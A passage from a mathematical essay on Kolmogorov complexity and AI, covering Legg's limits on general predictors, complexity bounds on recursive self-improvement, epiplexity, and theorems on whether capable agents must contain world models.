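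In every round, the predictor with the fewest errors makes another one. Suppose there are 1,000 predictors, and one of them never makes more than 5 errors. Then the predictor with the fewest errors always has at most 5 when it makes another. Each predictor can make at most 6 errors in this way, so after 6,000 rounds all of them would have at least 6, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works for any other limit, so every short predictor keeps making errors forever.

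A longer predictor can learn this sequence, for instance by containing the program that prints it. Legg concludes that the extra length must hold information that a predictor can't get from the sequence, however much of it the predictor reads. In his construction, this information is the number of valid short predictors.

### Success that nobody can prove

Legg shows that we cannot find arbitrarily powerful predictors by proving, in a given formal system, that particular programs are powerful. For any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity at most n", there is a number m such that the system proves no true statement of this form for any n above m.

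As in Chaitin's proof, a short program can search, for a given n, for the first proof that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print p. So p has a description of only slightly more than log₂ n bits plus a constant. But if p really learns all those sequences, its complexity must exceed n − c, which is impossible when n is large.

This assumes that the statement the search finds is true. We can drop the assumption if the system includes enough arithmetic to reproduce the proof of the lower bound. The system could then turn any proof that p learns all these sequences into a proof that K(p) > n − c. By Chaitin's theorem, a consistent system has no such proof when n − c exceeds its limit L. So m is at most about L plus a constant.

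Legg estimates, without giving a calculation, that m would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, so the code that searches through proofs would have to be very compact. Shen roughly estimated that L is at most 100,000 bits for natural choices. Both numbers are small compared with the size of modern software.

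Legg infers that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. But experiments can't establish that a predictor learns every sequence up to some complexity either, because no finite test can show whether it has made its last error. Experiments can only give evidence about the sequences we test. Mathematics can also provide narrower guarantees, and Legg's paper contains a good example.

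### How slow the hard sequences are

Legg's predictor needs the number h to determine how long to wait for slow programs. We can use a time limit instead if we ignore programs that exceed it. Legg describes a predictor that, after n symbols, runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs whose output has at least n + 1 symbols and begins with the observed ones, then predicts symbol n + 1 from the output of the program that comes first in a fixed order.

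This predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. From then on, that program always finishes in time. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order, and any that prints a different sequence eventually disagrees with the observations. The predictor is one fixed program, and it learns such sequences whatever their complexity, including those whose shortest program has a billion bits.

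Any program that computes a sequence this predictor can't learn must therefore take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth symbol, for infinitely many n. When n is 100, that many steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second. Legg adds that we could replace 2^n with a computable function that grows even faster, such as 2^(2^n), and still have a fixed predictor. He concludes that the sequences only complex predictors can learn are practically impossible to compute.

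This greatly reduces the practical importance of the lower bound. A predictor must have about n bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to n, but no real computer could keep producing the sequences that make those bits necessary. A short program is enough to predict every sequence that is computable within a generous time limit.

In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) repeat the theorems about complexity and provability and the estimate of 1,000, but leave out the result about slow sequences. They conclude that there is no hope for a computable and implementable algorithm that can learn any computable data. That is true if "any" includes data that would take longer than the age of the universe to produce, but a reader who doesn't know the omitted result could easily think the problem arises for ordinary data.

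The short predictor is not practical either. After 50 symbols, it has to run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, which would take the same computer about 160,000 years. It also tries a program only after seeing at least as many symbols as the program has bits. It therefore can't use a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe until it has seen at least 1,000 symbols, and its next guess then takes about 2^2002 steps. The result shows that a general predictor can be short, but not that it can be both short and fast.

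### Complexity that includes time

Legg points out that his lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that include running time. The proof only requires that reversing a predictor's guess adds little to the predictor's complexity, which is true for any reasonable measure.

Suppose a predictor p has L bits and never takes more than t steps to make a guess. The program that contradicts each of its guesses has L + c bits and needs only slightly more than t steps per symbol. So a predictor that learns every sequence that a program of at most n bits can print at t steps per symbol must either have more than about n bits or sometimes take about t steps or more to make a guess.

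A general predictor can therefore be short if it is slow, like the predictor with the time limit. If we combine length and running time in a single score, every general predictor gets a high score, but the score can come entirely from the running time. The version with time therefore doesn't show that general prediction requires a long program.

A predictor can't make up for a short description in this way if it has less time per guess than the sequence's program takes per symbol. It needs about n bits to learn all such sequences. These sequences can take little computation to produce, unlike the ones that defeat all short predictors. In a repeated guessing game, an opponent with a copy of a fast predictor can run it before each move and do the opposite, which takes hardly more time than running the predictor. The fast predictor will never learn the opponent's moves, though a slower one could.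 So the diagonal argument matters in practice when someone can inspect a predictor and wants it to fail.

Legg considers whether more realistic assumptions would avoid his results. Giving predictors abilities that no computer has would defeat the purpose of finding a computable theory, and limiting their resources only makes their task harder. Limiting the time or memory used to produce the sequences makes the problem trivial if predictors still have unlimited time. He suggests limiting both the sequences and the predictors and asking how quickly a predictor learns, but expects this analysis to be much more difficult.

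### Must capable AI be complex and hard to interpret?

Legg's theorem is not enough to show that more capable AI systems will inevitably be more complicated, and so harder to understand. People sometimes cite it for this conclusion, which needs several assumptions that the theorem doesn't support.

The argument that a capable AI must be complex assumes that it must learn every sequence up to some high complexity. Most of the program length that the theorem requires is needed to eliminate errors on sequences that are rare or extremely slow to compute. An AI could be far better than people at science or engineering without learning any of these. Legg draws the conclusion only for extremely general predictors, and contrasts them with Solomonoff's predictor, which is simple to define but which no program can compute.

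The theorem also applies to the complexity of the learning program before it has seen any data. For a language model, that program consists of the architecture, the training procedure and the starting parameters, which together can have a fairly short description. The trained parameters contain billions of bits, but many of them come from the training text. As the earlier counts showed, a model that can reproduce many unrelated facts needs enough bits to store them. This may well be a reason for capable systems to be large, but it is separate from the theorem and applies even when a short program does the training.

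If we stop training and treat the finished model itself as the predictor, the theorem applies to its parameters. It implies that a model that takes a trillion bits to describe fails to predict some sequence that an only slightly longer program can generate. But this gives us no reason to think that a model with half as many bits would be worse at any task we care about.

A long program isn't necessarily hard to interpret. Legg's predictor for sequences of complexity up to a million has about a million bits, and we know exactly what it does. Nearly all of those bits are the digits of h, and the rest are instructions to wait for h programs and follow one that fits. We can't check whether a proposed value of h is correct, and understanding the program better wouldn't change that.

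Short programs can also be very hard to understand. A few lines of code can take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat with the result until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the number always reaches 1, but no one has been able to prove it.

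## Can a program create something more complex than itself?

Legg proved that a predictor needs a long description to learn every sequence up to a high complexity. Could a short program get around this by writing a better program, which then writes an even better one? Skeptics sometimes argue that no program can create anything more complex than itself. This is a theorem in one sense, but it limits self-improvement much less than it seems to.

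### The bound on outputs

Suppose a program f turns an input x into an output f(x). Anyone who has f and the shortest program for x can produce f(x) by running the program for x and passing the result to f. Therefore

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is the length of the instructions that connect the two programs. If f takes no input, its output has a complexity of at most K(f) plus a constant. A million-bit program can print a file of a trillion bits, but the complexity of the file is then at most about a million, because the program is a description of it.

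Now consider a closed program, one that receives nothing from outside, not even random bits. It starts as P₀ and keeps rewriting its own code. To describe the version that exists after t steps, we need only P₀, the number t, and fixed instructions to run P₀ for t steps and print the result:

K(Pₜ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(t) + c.

Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so after 2^100 steps the program has gained at most roughly 100 bits, plus about 14 to mark where the number ends. A program that rewrote itself a billion times a second for a century would gain about 62 bits, roughly the size of eight characters of text. Even these bits come only from an outside observer's choice of when to look. If the program's own code determines when it stops, its final version is its output, and the term K(t) disappears.

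Counting shows that a very simple program that never repeats itself has to become more complex, though extremely slowly. If its first 2^100 versions are all different, fewer than 1% of them can have descriptions shorter than 93 bits, because there aren't enough short programs.

### Mahoney's self-improving programs

In the mailing-list post *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) listed arguments against recursive self-improvement, including that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. He wanted a model in which agents improve themselves without outside information or an external test of their performance.

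Mahoney proposed such a model in a 2010 paper. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes its definitions. A goal assigns a score to every whole number, and a program pursues the goal if it outputs numbers with ever higher scores as it gets more time. Roughly, program Q improves on program P if Q's score is higher at some point and P doesn't overtake it later. The condition as Yampolskiy prints it contradicts itself, but this is presumably what Mahoney meant. A program is recursively self-improving if it writes a program that improves on it, which writes another improvement, and so on forever.

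Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a sequence grows at most in proportion to log n, because the first program and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that very little knowledge could be gained in practice.

But the logarithm limits only the length of a program's description, and the score can still grow enormously. Suppose the goal is to output numbers that are as large as possible. The first program, given t steps, prints t times a stored number, which is 2. Each later program is identical except that it stores the square of the previous program's number. With enough time to print its answer, each program beats the one before. After 20 rewrites, the stored number has more than 300,000 digits, but we can describe the new program by giving the first one and the number 20. Nothing in this sequence is intelligent, and in *A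 model of RSI*, a 2008 mailing-list discussion, Mahoney called his own example of self-improvement "rather trivial", but the sequence still meets the definition.

Yampolskiy mentions in the same place that Yudkowsky has considered logarithmic returns on self-improvement, but that logarithm has a different source. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) bases it on the observation that many search problems require exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance. An AI that puts work w into improving itself might then gain only about log w. This could be a serious obstacle, but it depends on how hard the problems are, and Mahoney's theorem is not evidence for it.

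### Is a better program more complex?

A Twitter user, @atroyn, used the bound on outputs to argue that recursive self-improvement is impossible, on the assumption that a program that predicts better must be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the assumption. A short program can specify a good general method of reasoning, while a bad reasoner can make mistakes that take any number of bits to describe. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program needs less data and predicts better.

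Attaching a billion random bits to a chess program raises its complexity by nearly a billion bits but doesn't improve its play.

Some readers thought @atroyn meant the original program to be the shortest possible at its level of accuracy. Any more accurate program would then be longer, and if it were much longer, the original couldn't write it. That reasoning is correct, but as a commenter points out, a program written by people is unlikely to be the shortest possible at its level. Such a program could have a successor that is both shorter and more accurate.

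Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. AlphaZero is a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Another commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. Their complexities are almost equal, because the code differs only in the number of games, which takes at most 67 bits to write plus a few to mark its end. But for anyone who wants to play Go right away, the version with 10^20 games of training would be much stronger.

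This example also counters an argument that Yampolskiy presents as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the original program's solution, so the original could solve the problem after all. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as that agent. But if we count everything a program would eventually do as something it can do now, then AlphaZero was a master before its first game. By that standard, no program ever improves, and neither does a child who will one day learn calculus. A rewrite can still change what a program can do within a given time, which is what matters to a user or an opponent. A program can also make its own code run faster, or start a million copies of itself, with hardly any increase in complexity.

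Yampolskiy doesn't conclude that self-improvement will fail. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he summarises his 2015 work as saying that a technological singularity may not happen but probably will.

### Programs that receive data

The log t bound no longer applies once a program receives data. If the data are x, the version after t steps can have a complexity of up to K(P₀) + K(x) + K(t) plus a constant. Reading one gigabyte of data can therefore add as many as 8 billion bits of complexity. A program that receives no data would need about 2^(8,000,000,000) steps to gain as much.

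Only incompressible data, such as noise, supply the full 8 billion bits, and noise wouldn't help the program do anything useful. A gigabyte of text or measurements supplies fewer bits, but those bits can be about things the program needs to know. Mahoney gives an example in his 2008 post, estimating that human genes contain 10^7 bits of information and that the brain they produce can learn 10^9. This doesn't contradict his theorem, because his model deliberately excludes outside information and so doesn't cover a system that reads the internet or runs experiments.

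### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

The bound implies that computation adds almost no information, so it is puzzling where the information in a closed program like AlphaZero comes from. AlphaZero learns without human games, from only the rules and a training procedure, which are both simple to describe. Yet its trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, the value of pieces and strategy.

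*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kolmogorov complexity gives an unhelpful answer because it assumes an observer with unlimited time, for whom the training program and the trained network are almost equivalent. The paper defines a measure for observers who have to finish within a time limit T.

Let X be a random dataset. A model P is a program that runs within the limit and assigns a probability to every possible dataset. To send the dataset to someone, we can first send the model, which takes |P| bits, and then encode the data with its help, which takes about log₂(1/P(X)) bits. Let P* be the model that makes the expected total

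|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

as small as possible. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of X, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The expected length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

A sequence of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short model captures all of its structure. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A secure pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits. Its output scores like coin tosses on both measures, although the output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about k plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is close to n for an observer whose running time grows no faster than some power of the length. The proof assumes that secure generators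 exist, as most cryptographers believe.

So computation can create apparent randomness. To test whether it can also create structure, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule is therefore a table of eight answers, like the behaviour of the toy mind with three-bit inputs, and there are 256 possible rules. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later.

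| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The models quickly learned rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as they got more computation. The programs that generated the data differ only in the eight bits that specify the rule, so their Kolmogorov complexities are nearly the same.

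These values are estimates. One method is the subtraction used for the Pythia models. A more rigorous one counts the bits needed to train a student model on text generated by a teacher model. The subtraction typically gives values several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

A learner may even need skills that the program that generates the data never uses. In another experiment, a generator filled a table with random probabilities for which of eight symbols would come next, given the current one, and used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The model saw the sequence and part of the table. To predict well, it had to use the visible part and infer the rest from the sequence, while the generator only had to look up each probability. The estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the model saw all of it or none.

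### Does epiplexity resolve the puzzle?

I think a program can create something more complex than itself, for an observer with limited time. AlphaZero's self-play produces structure that is new to anyone who can't run the self-play, while the Kolmogorov bound still holds for an observer with enough time to run it. Another experiment with rule 54 shows how the answer changes with the time available. Models that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn how patterns move and collide, and their epiplexity rose with more computation. Above a certain compute budget, models that worked through the intermediate rows became the better choice. Total description length and epiplexity then both fell abruptly, probably because these models had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

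Access to the generating program can have a similar effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, gives the example of a risk model that learns about financial crises from a simulator. If the risk model also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated prices can collapse, though presumably the model needs enough time to run the code.

Finzi and colleagues have proved less than the experiments suggest. They think that probably no fixed bound limits the epiplexity of a program's output based on the program's length, but they haven't proved it. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They acknowledge that this is very little structure compared with that in natural data.

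Epiplexity also doesn't measure capability. Chess data had higher epiplexity when each game gave the final position before the moves than when the moves came first. After further training, the models that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging who was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues say that a model may extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task. The models that worked through every row of rule 54 had less structure but described the data better. So anyone who replaces Kolmogorov complexity with epiplexity in an argument about self-improvement still has to show that higher epiplexity makes a program better at something.

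### What a closed program cannot gain

A program that improves itself without outside input still faces some limits. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* notes that if someone tosses a coin out of a program's sight, the program can't learn the result by writing a more intelligent successor. It can print all 2^1000 possible results of a thousand tosses, but it can't tell which of them happened, while a much less intelligent program could if it watched the tosses through a camera.

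Legg's lower bound gives another limit. A closed program of a million bits that rewrites itself a billion times a second for a century can't produce a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to two million bits, unless the constants in the two bounds are very large. Mahoney, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, cites Legg's paper and asks whether a simpler program could make up for its lack of knowledge with brute-force computation. Legg's short predictor shows that a simpler program could, given enough time, for every sequence that is computable within a generous time limit.

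Within these limits, how far a program can improve itself depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it produces more. He describes scenarios in which self-improvement fizzles out, gradually speeds up economic growth, or becomes explosive, and the bound on complexity allows all three. To decide between them, we would need to know how hard it is to find better algorithms and how much computation they save. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody understood the space of such algorithms well enough to calculate this.

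## Must a short program that does well in many environments model them?

A program that did well in thousands of unfamiliar environments would seem to need a way to find out how each one works and choose its actions accordingly. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. If it does, we can infer something about how a program works inside from how well it does. This would help us predict what the program will do in untested situations, since two programs that have behaved the same way so far may behave differently later if they work differently inside.

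### A table that behaves like an agent

A look-up table can do well without modeling its environment. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 60% or 40%, with both equally likely. A mind watches 20 tosses and then guesses which way the coin is biased. The best policy is to guess the side that came up more often. A table can store the best guess for each of the 2^20 possible sequences in about a million bits. It makes the same guesses as a program that counts heads, without counting anything.

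The counting program may need only a few hundred bits, depending on the reference machine, and its length hardly grows with the number of tosses. The table takes about a trillion bits for 40 tosses, and for 300 it has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A limit of 10,000 bits therefore excludes the table even for 20 tosses but allows the counting program.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) turns this into a test for a program whose length we know but whose code we can't read. Suppose the program gives the right output for n inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different. A table that stores them has 2n entries, and telling that many entries apart takes an average of at least log₂(2n) bits each, so the table takes at least 2n log₂(2n) bits. If a 10,000-bit program gives the right output for 502 such inputs, it can't be a table of this kind. A table that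 lists its answers in a fixed order doesn't have to store the inputs, so ruling it out takes about twice as many.

Passing the tests doesn't show what the program is instead. It could compute a different function that agrees on the inputs tested so far, or it could be partly a table. In the coin example, a program could count the heads and look up its guess in a table with 21 rows, one for each possible count. One commenter on Harwood's essay remarks that almost all real programs mix calculation with look-up, and that which algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether it is a table.

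### What is left when the tables are gone

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) tries to state a theorem based on Garrabrant's question. He calls any program that receives observations and returns actions a policy, and keeps the word "agent" for policies with a particular structure. An agent has a model of the world, which it updates as observations arrive. It also has a planning module, which uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values, which it uses to choose among those results.

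Altair imagines running every policy in every environment of some large class for a fixed time, and discarding those that perform below a certain standard. Many of the survivors may be look-up tables, so Altair also discards policies with long descriptions. If a successful table has a regular pattern, a shorter program that uses the pattern may survive in its place. Altair hopes that the survivors become more agent-like as the running time and required performance increase and the length limit decreases. Ideally, one could calculate the least amount of agent structure a program must have from its length, running time and performance.

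If the length limit is too low, no program performs well, so Altair keeps it at or above the length of at least one true agent. The class of environments also has to be varied enough. If it contains only mazes without loops, and success means reaching the end, a very short program that always follows the left-hand wall succeeds in all of them without a map or a plan.

The wall-follower would fail in a more varied class of environments, but other short programs might do well in all of them without being agents in Altair's sense. A length limit rules out large tables, but the argument so far doesn't show that only agents remain. Altair says his statement is "still not a conjecture" because he hasn't defined most of its terms, including the amount of agent structure. He adds that a disproof would be just as exciting as a proof.

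### The good regulator theorem

Cyberneticians made a stronger claim much earlier. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider regulators meant to keep a system's outcomes steady, such as air traffic control around an airport. They say their theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory", and that it gives brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain is a regulator for its owner's survival.

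In their theorem, the system is in one of several states, each with a known probability. The regulator responds to each state with an action, perhaps chosen at random, and the state and action together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action.

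To prove it, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. It could instead take the action whose outcome is already more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. So all the actions it may take in a given state lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one action for each state and drop the others without changing the outcomes.

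Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator of a system is a function from the system's states to actions, and they call this function a model of the system. By "simplest" they mean free of needless randomness, so the theorem doesn't limit the length of the regulator's program. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are unnecessarily complex.

This is a very weak notion of a model. An airport controller who keeps every plane on the ground makes the outcome perfectly predictable, and so counts as an optimal regulator. Taking the same action in every state is a function from states to actions, so it counts as a "model" of the traffic. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system directly, so it doesn't have to infer the state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title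 and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics.

Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept that these systems seem to contradict a general version of the good regulator theorem. They prove instead that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as if it had a model. Because this result is partly about the observer's interpretation, it can't show what the program itself contains.

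### A regulator that has to remember

Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator its observations in two parts. The regulator receives the first part, stores some information about it, and then receives the second part, which determines what problem it has to solve. It must choose the best action using only the stored information and the second part. Wentworth asks what the regulator has to store if it keeps as little information as possible.

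In the coin example, the first part is the record of 20 tosses. If the second part is always the question of which way the coin is biased, one bit of memory is enough, because the mind only has to remember which side was ahead. But suppose the second part is an offer of a bet on the bias, at varying odds. After 11 heads and 9 tails, the probability that the coin favours heads is 69%, and after 12 heads and 8 tails it is 84%. A mind that remembers only that heads was ahead can't distinguish these cases, so it will choose wrongly in one of them if the bet is worth taking only when that probability is above 75%.

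If every such bet may come up, the mind must distinguish all 21 possible counts of heads. It doesn't need the order of the tosses, which has no bearing on the bias. The least it can store is therefore the count or something equivalent, and each count corresponds to a different probability that the coin favours heads. Wentworth proves more generally that if the later problems are varied enough to separate any two states of belief, an optimal regulator with the smallest possible memory stores exactly the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would assign to the system's states.

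This deserves to be called a model much more than a function from states to actions does. But the conclusion depends on a demanding condition, that the regulator store as little as possible, because a regulator that stores all 20 tosses can bet just as well. The conclusion is also about the contents of the memory, not the program that fills it. Wentworth's theorem would still apply if the program used a table with a million rows to convert each record of tosses into the right count.

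### Regulation as compression

The internal model principle, an engineering theorem that Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, does establish something about structure. In these systems, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. For constant disturbances, this copy is a component that adds up past errors. A simple on/off thermostat has no such component, and the temperature cycles around the chosen setting without settling on it.

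In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) looks for a result that doesn't require linear systems or perfect control. He treats the world W and the regulator R as two programs that interact for a fixed number of steps and produce an output string. R is good if this string has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the string W produces with R switched off. The gap Δ is the difference between the two complexities. A thermostat is good in this sense because it turns an irregular temperature record into one with a shorter description.

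Ruffini measures how far R models W by the number of bits the two programs share:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest program that describes both. If M is positive, knowing the regulator makes the world easier to describe. He then gives every pair of programs a prior weight of 2 to the minus its joint description length and asks which pairs probably produced the observed output x. The probability of a particular pair is at most about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)). Since W can print the unregulated string by itself, W is at least about as complex as that string. Combining these facts gives

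P(W,R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

for some constant C. A pair that shares few bits but produces a large gap is therefore very improbable.

This bound is correct for each pair, but Ruffini infers from it that M is probably almost as large as Δ. He puts the probability that M falls short by k bits or more at no more than a constant times 2^(−k). That doesn't follow, because a huge number of pairs may share few bits. For example, a world could contain 1,000 random bits and an off switch. It prints the random bits unless the regulator presses the switch, in which case it prints 1,000 zeros. The gap is about 1,000 bits. A regulator that only presses the switch shares almost no information with the world, since it works equally well whatever the random bits are.

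Each of these worlds has a probability of about 2^(−1000), as the bound requires. But there are 2^1000 of them, so their combined probability is a fixed fraction that doesn't shrink if we replace 1,000 with a million. Ruffini's inference would make this combined probability vanishingly small. The example also shows why a large gap needn't indicate a detailed model. A regulator can't share more bits with the world than it has, give or take a constant, yet a very short regulator can remove any amount of disorder if the world contains a switch for doing so.

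### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

The off switch is enough if the only goal is a quiet world. An agent that can pursue many different goals in the same world has to know more about it, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. The paper uses "world model" to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the probabilities that action a in state s leads to state s′. The term also covers many other things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

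The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent is a fixed rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve. The result assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or how it works inside.

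Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it, and we want to recover this number from the robot's choices. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left first, then push the door 100 times and see it open at most k times. Or it can turn right first, then push the door 100 times and see it open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its first move is in effect a bet on whether the door will open more than k times.

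For k = 29, the door will open more than 29 times with probability 0.54, so an optimal robot turns right. For k = 30, it will open at most 30 times with probability 0.55, so the robot turns left. We try each k, see that the robot switches at 30, and estimate the probability as 30/100. A robot that achieves only half the best possible success rate may switch at a different k, but it must be between 28 and 32. Outside that range, the worse bet would be less than half as likely to succeed as the better one.

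Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole set of transition probabilities. If p is a true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A hundred attempts make a goal of depth 201, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first move is another. For the door, the guaranteed errors are:

| Success rate, as a share of the best possible | Error at depth 201 | Error at depth 20,001 |
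|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that rarely succeeds must therefore contain accurate probabilities if its success rate holds up for long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. A door that opens once in a thousand pushes will probably stay shut for 100 pushes, so the best bet is the same as for a door that never opens. An agent that handles only goals of this length doesn't need to distinguish the two doors.

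The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose one button rings a bell with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2. An agent that wants the bell to ring at the next step presses the first button, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent put no limits on any single transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but not how likely that action is to work.

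### What the recovered model shows

To test the method, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. They used a simpler set of bets than in the proof. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them.

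But these agents had an explicit model and planned with it. The method had access only to their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can recover an existing model, but not of whether agents trained without a model end up with one. Richens and colleagues rely on the theorem to argue that they do, and conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents.

Whether this answers Garrabrant's question depends on what it means to contain a model. The theorem shows that the agent's choices determine the transition probabilities, so the information must be somewhere in the agent. A gigantic table that lists a good action for every history and every goal also satisfies the assumptions, and we could recover the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

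The bets are also unusual goals. Few people would ask a robot to make sure that a door opens at most 30 times, and an agent could do everything we ask of it well and still fail at this. The proof requires only a small set of such goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work. They leave open what an agent must know when it can't see the whole state, a case that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses.

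### Short programs in many environments

Ruffini's theorem is the only one of these theorems about models that uses program length. Conant and Ashby assume optimal performance without needless randomness, and Wentworth adds a limit on memory. Richens and colleagues assume only good performance, but their theorem is about many goals in one environment, so it doesn't directly cover a program that does well in many environments.

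Suppose two worlds are identical except that the door opens with probability 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the other. A program that has just started can't tell which world it is in, so it must make the same first bet in both. If it bets that the door will open at most 50 times out of 100, it will almost certainly fail in the second world, and the opposite bet will almost certainly fail in the first. No program can be competent in both worlds from the start, so a fair standard has to allow it some time to learn.

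After that period, the theorem applies to the program together with its memory. Suppose a world has 1,000 doors, each with its own probability of opening, and the trained agent's bets fix each probability to within 0.05. One set of bets then covers a range of at most 0.1 for each door, so covering all such worlds takes at least 10^1000 sets of bets. In some worlds, the program and its memory must therefore together contain at least 3,300 bits. If the program has only 500 bits, about 2,800 must come from what it has observed.

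A short program that does well in all these environments must get the relevant information about each one from its observations, because it is too short to contain a model of each. Legg's short predictor does this by running other programs against its observations and using one that fits them. In this sense, a short program that succeeds at enough different goals in many environments must learn models of them.

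The performance theorem shows that the trained agent has the information, and the length limit shows that its program doesn't hold a complete table of actions, but together they still don't prove the theorem Altair wants. The agent could store the 1,000 probabilities and consult them whenever it gets a new goal, as a planner would. It could also store the same information in a compressed set of rules for acting, with no separate part that predicts and no search through possible plans. Ruling this out would require proving that every such set of rules either takes more bits than a model and a planner or performs worse.

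## What changes when short descriptions get more weight than long ones?

Under a length limit, all programs short enough to qualify get equal weight and longer ones get none. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous a few years later, instead includes every hypothesis a program can express and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. Predictions that use these weights come with a strong guarantee, although no computer can calculate them exactly.

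### A weighted average of hypotheses

A hypothesis here is a program that gives each string x a probability μᵢ(x), the probability that the data begin with x. We give every hypothesis i a positive weight w(i), with a total of at most 1, and take the weighted average:

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

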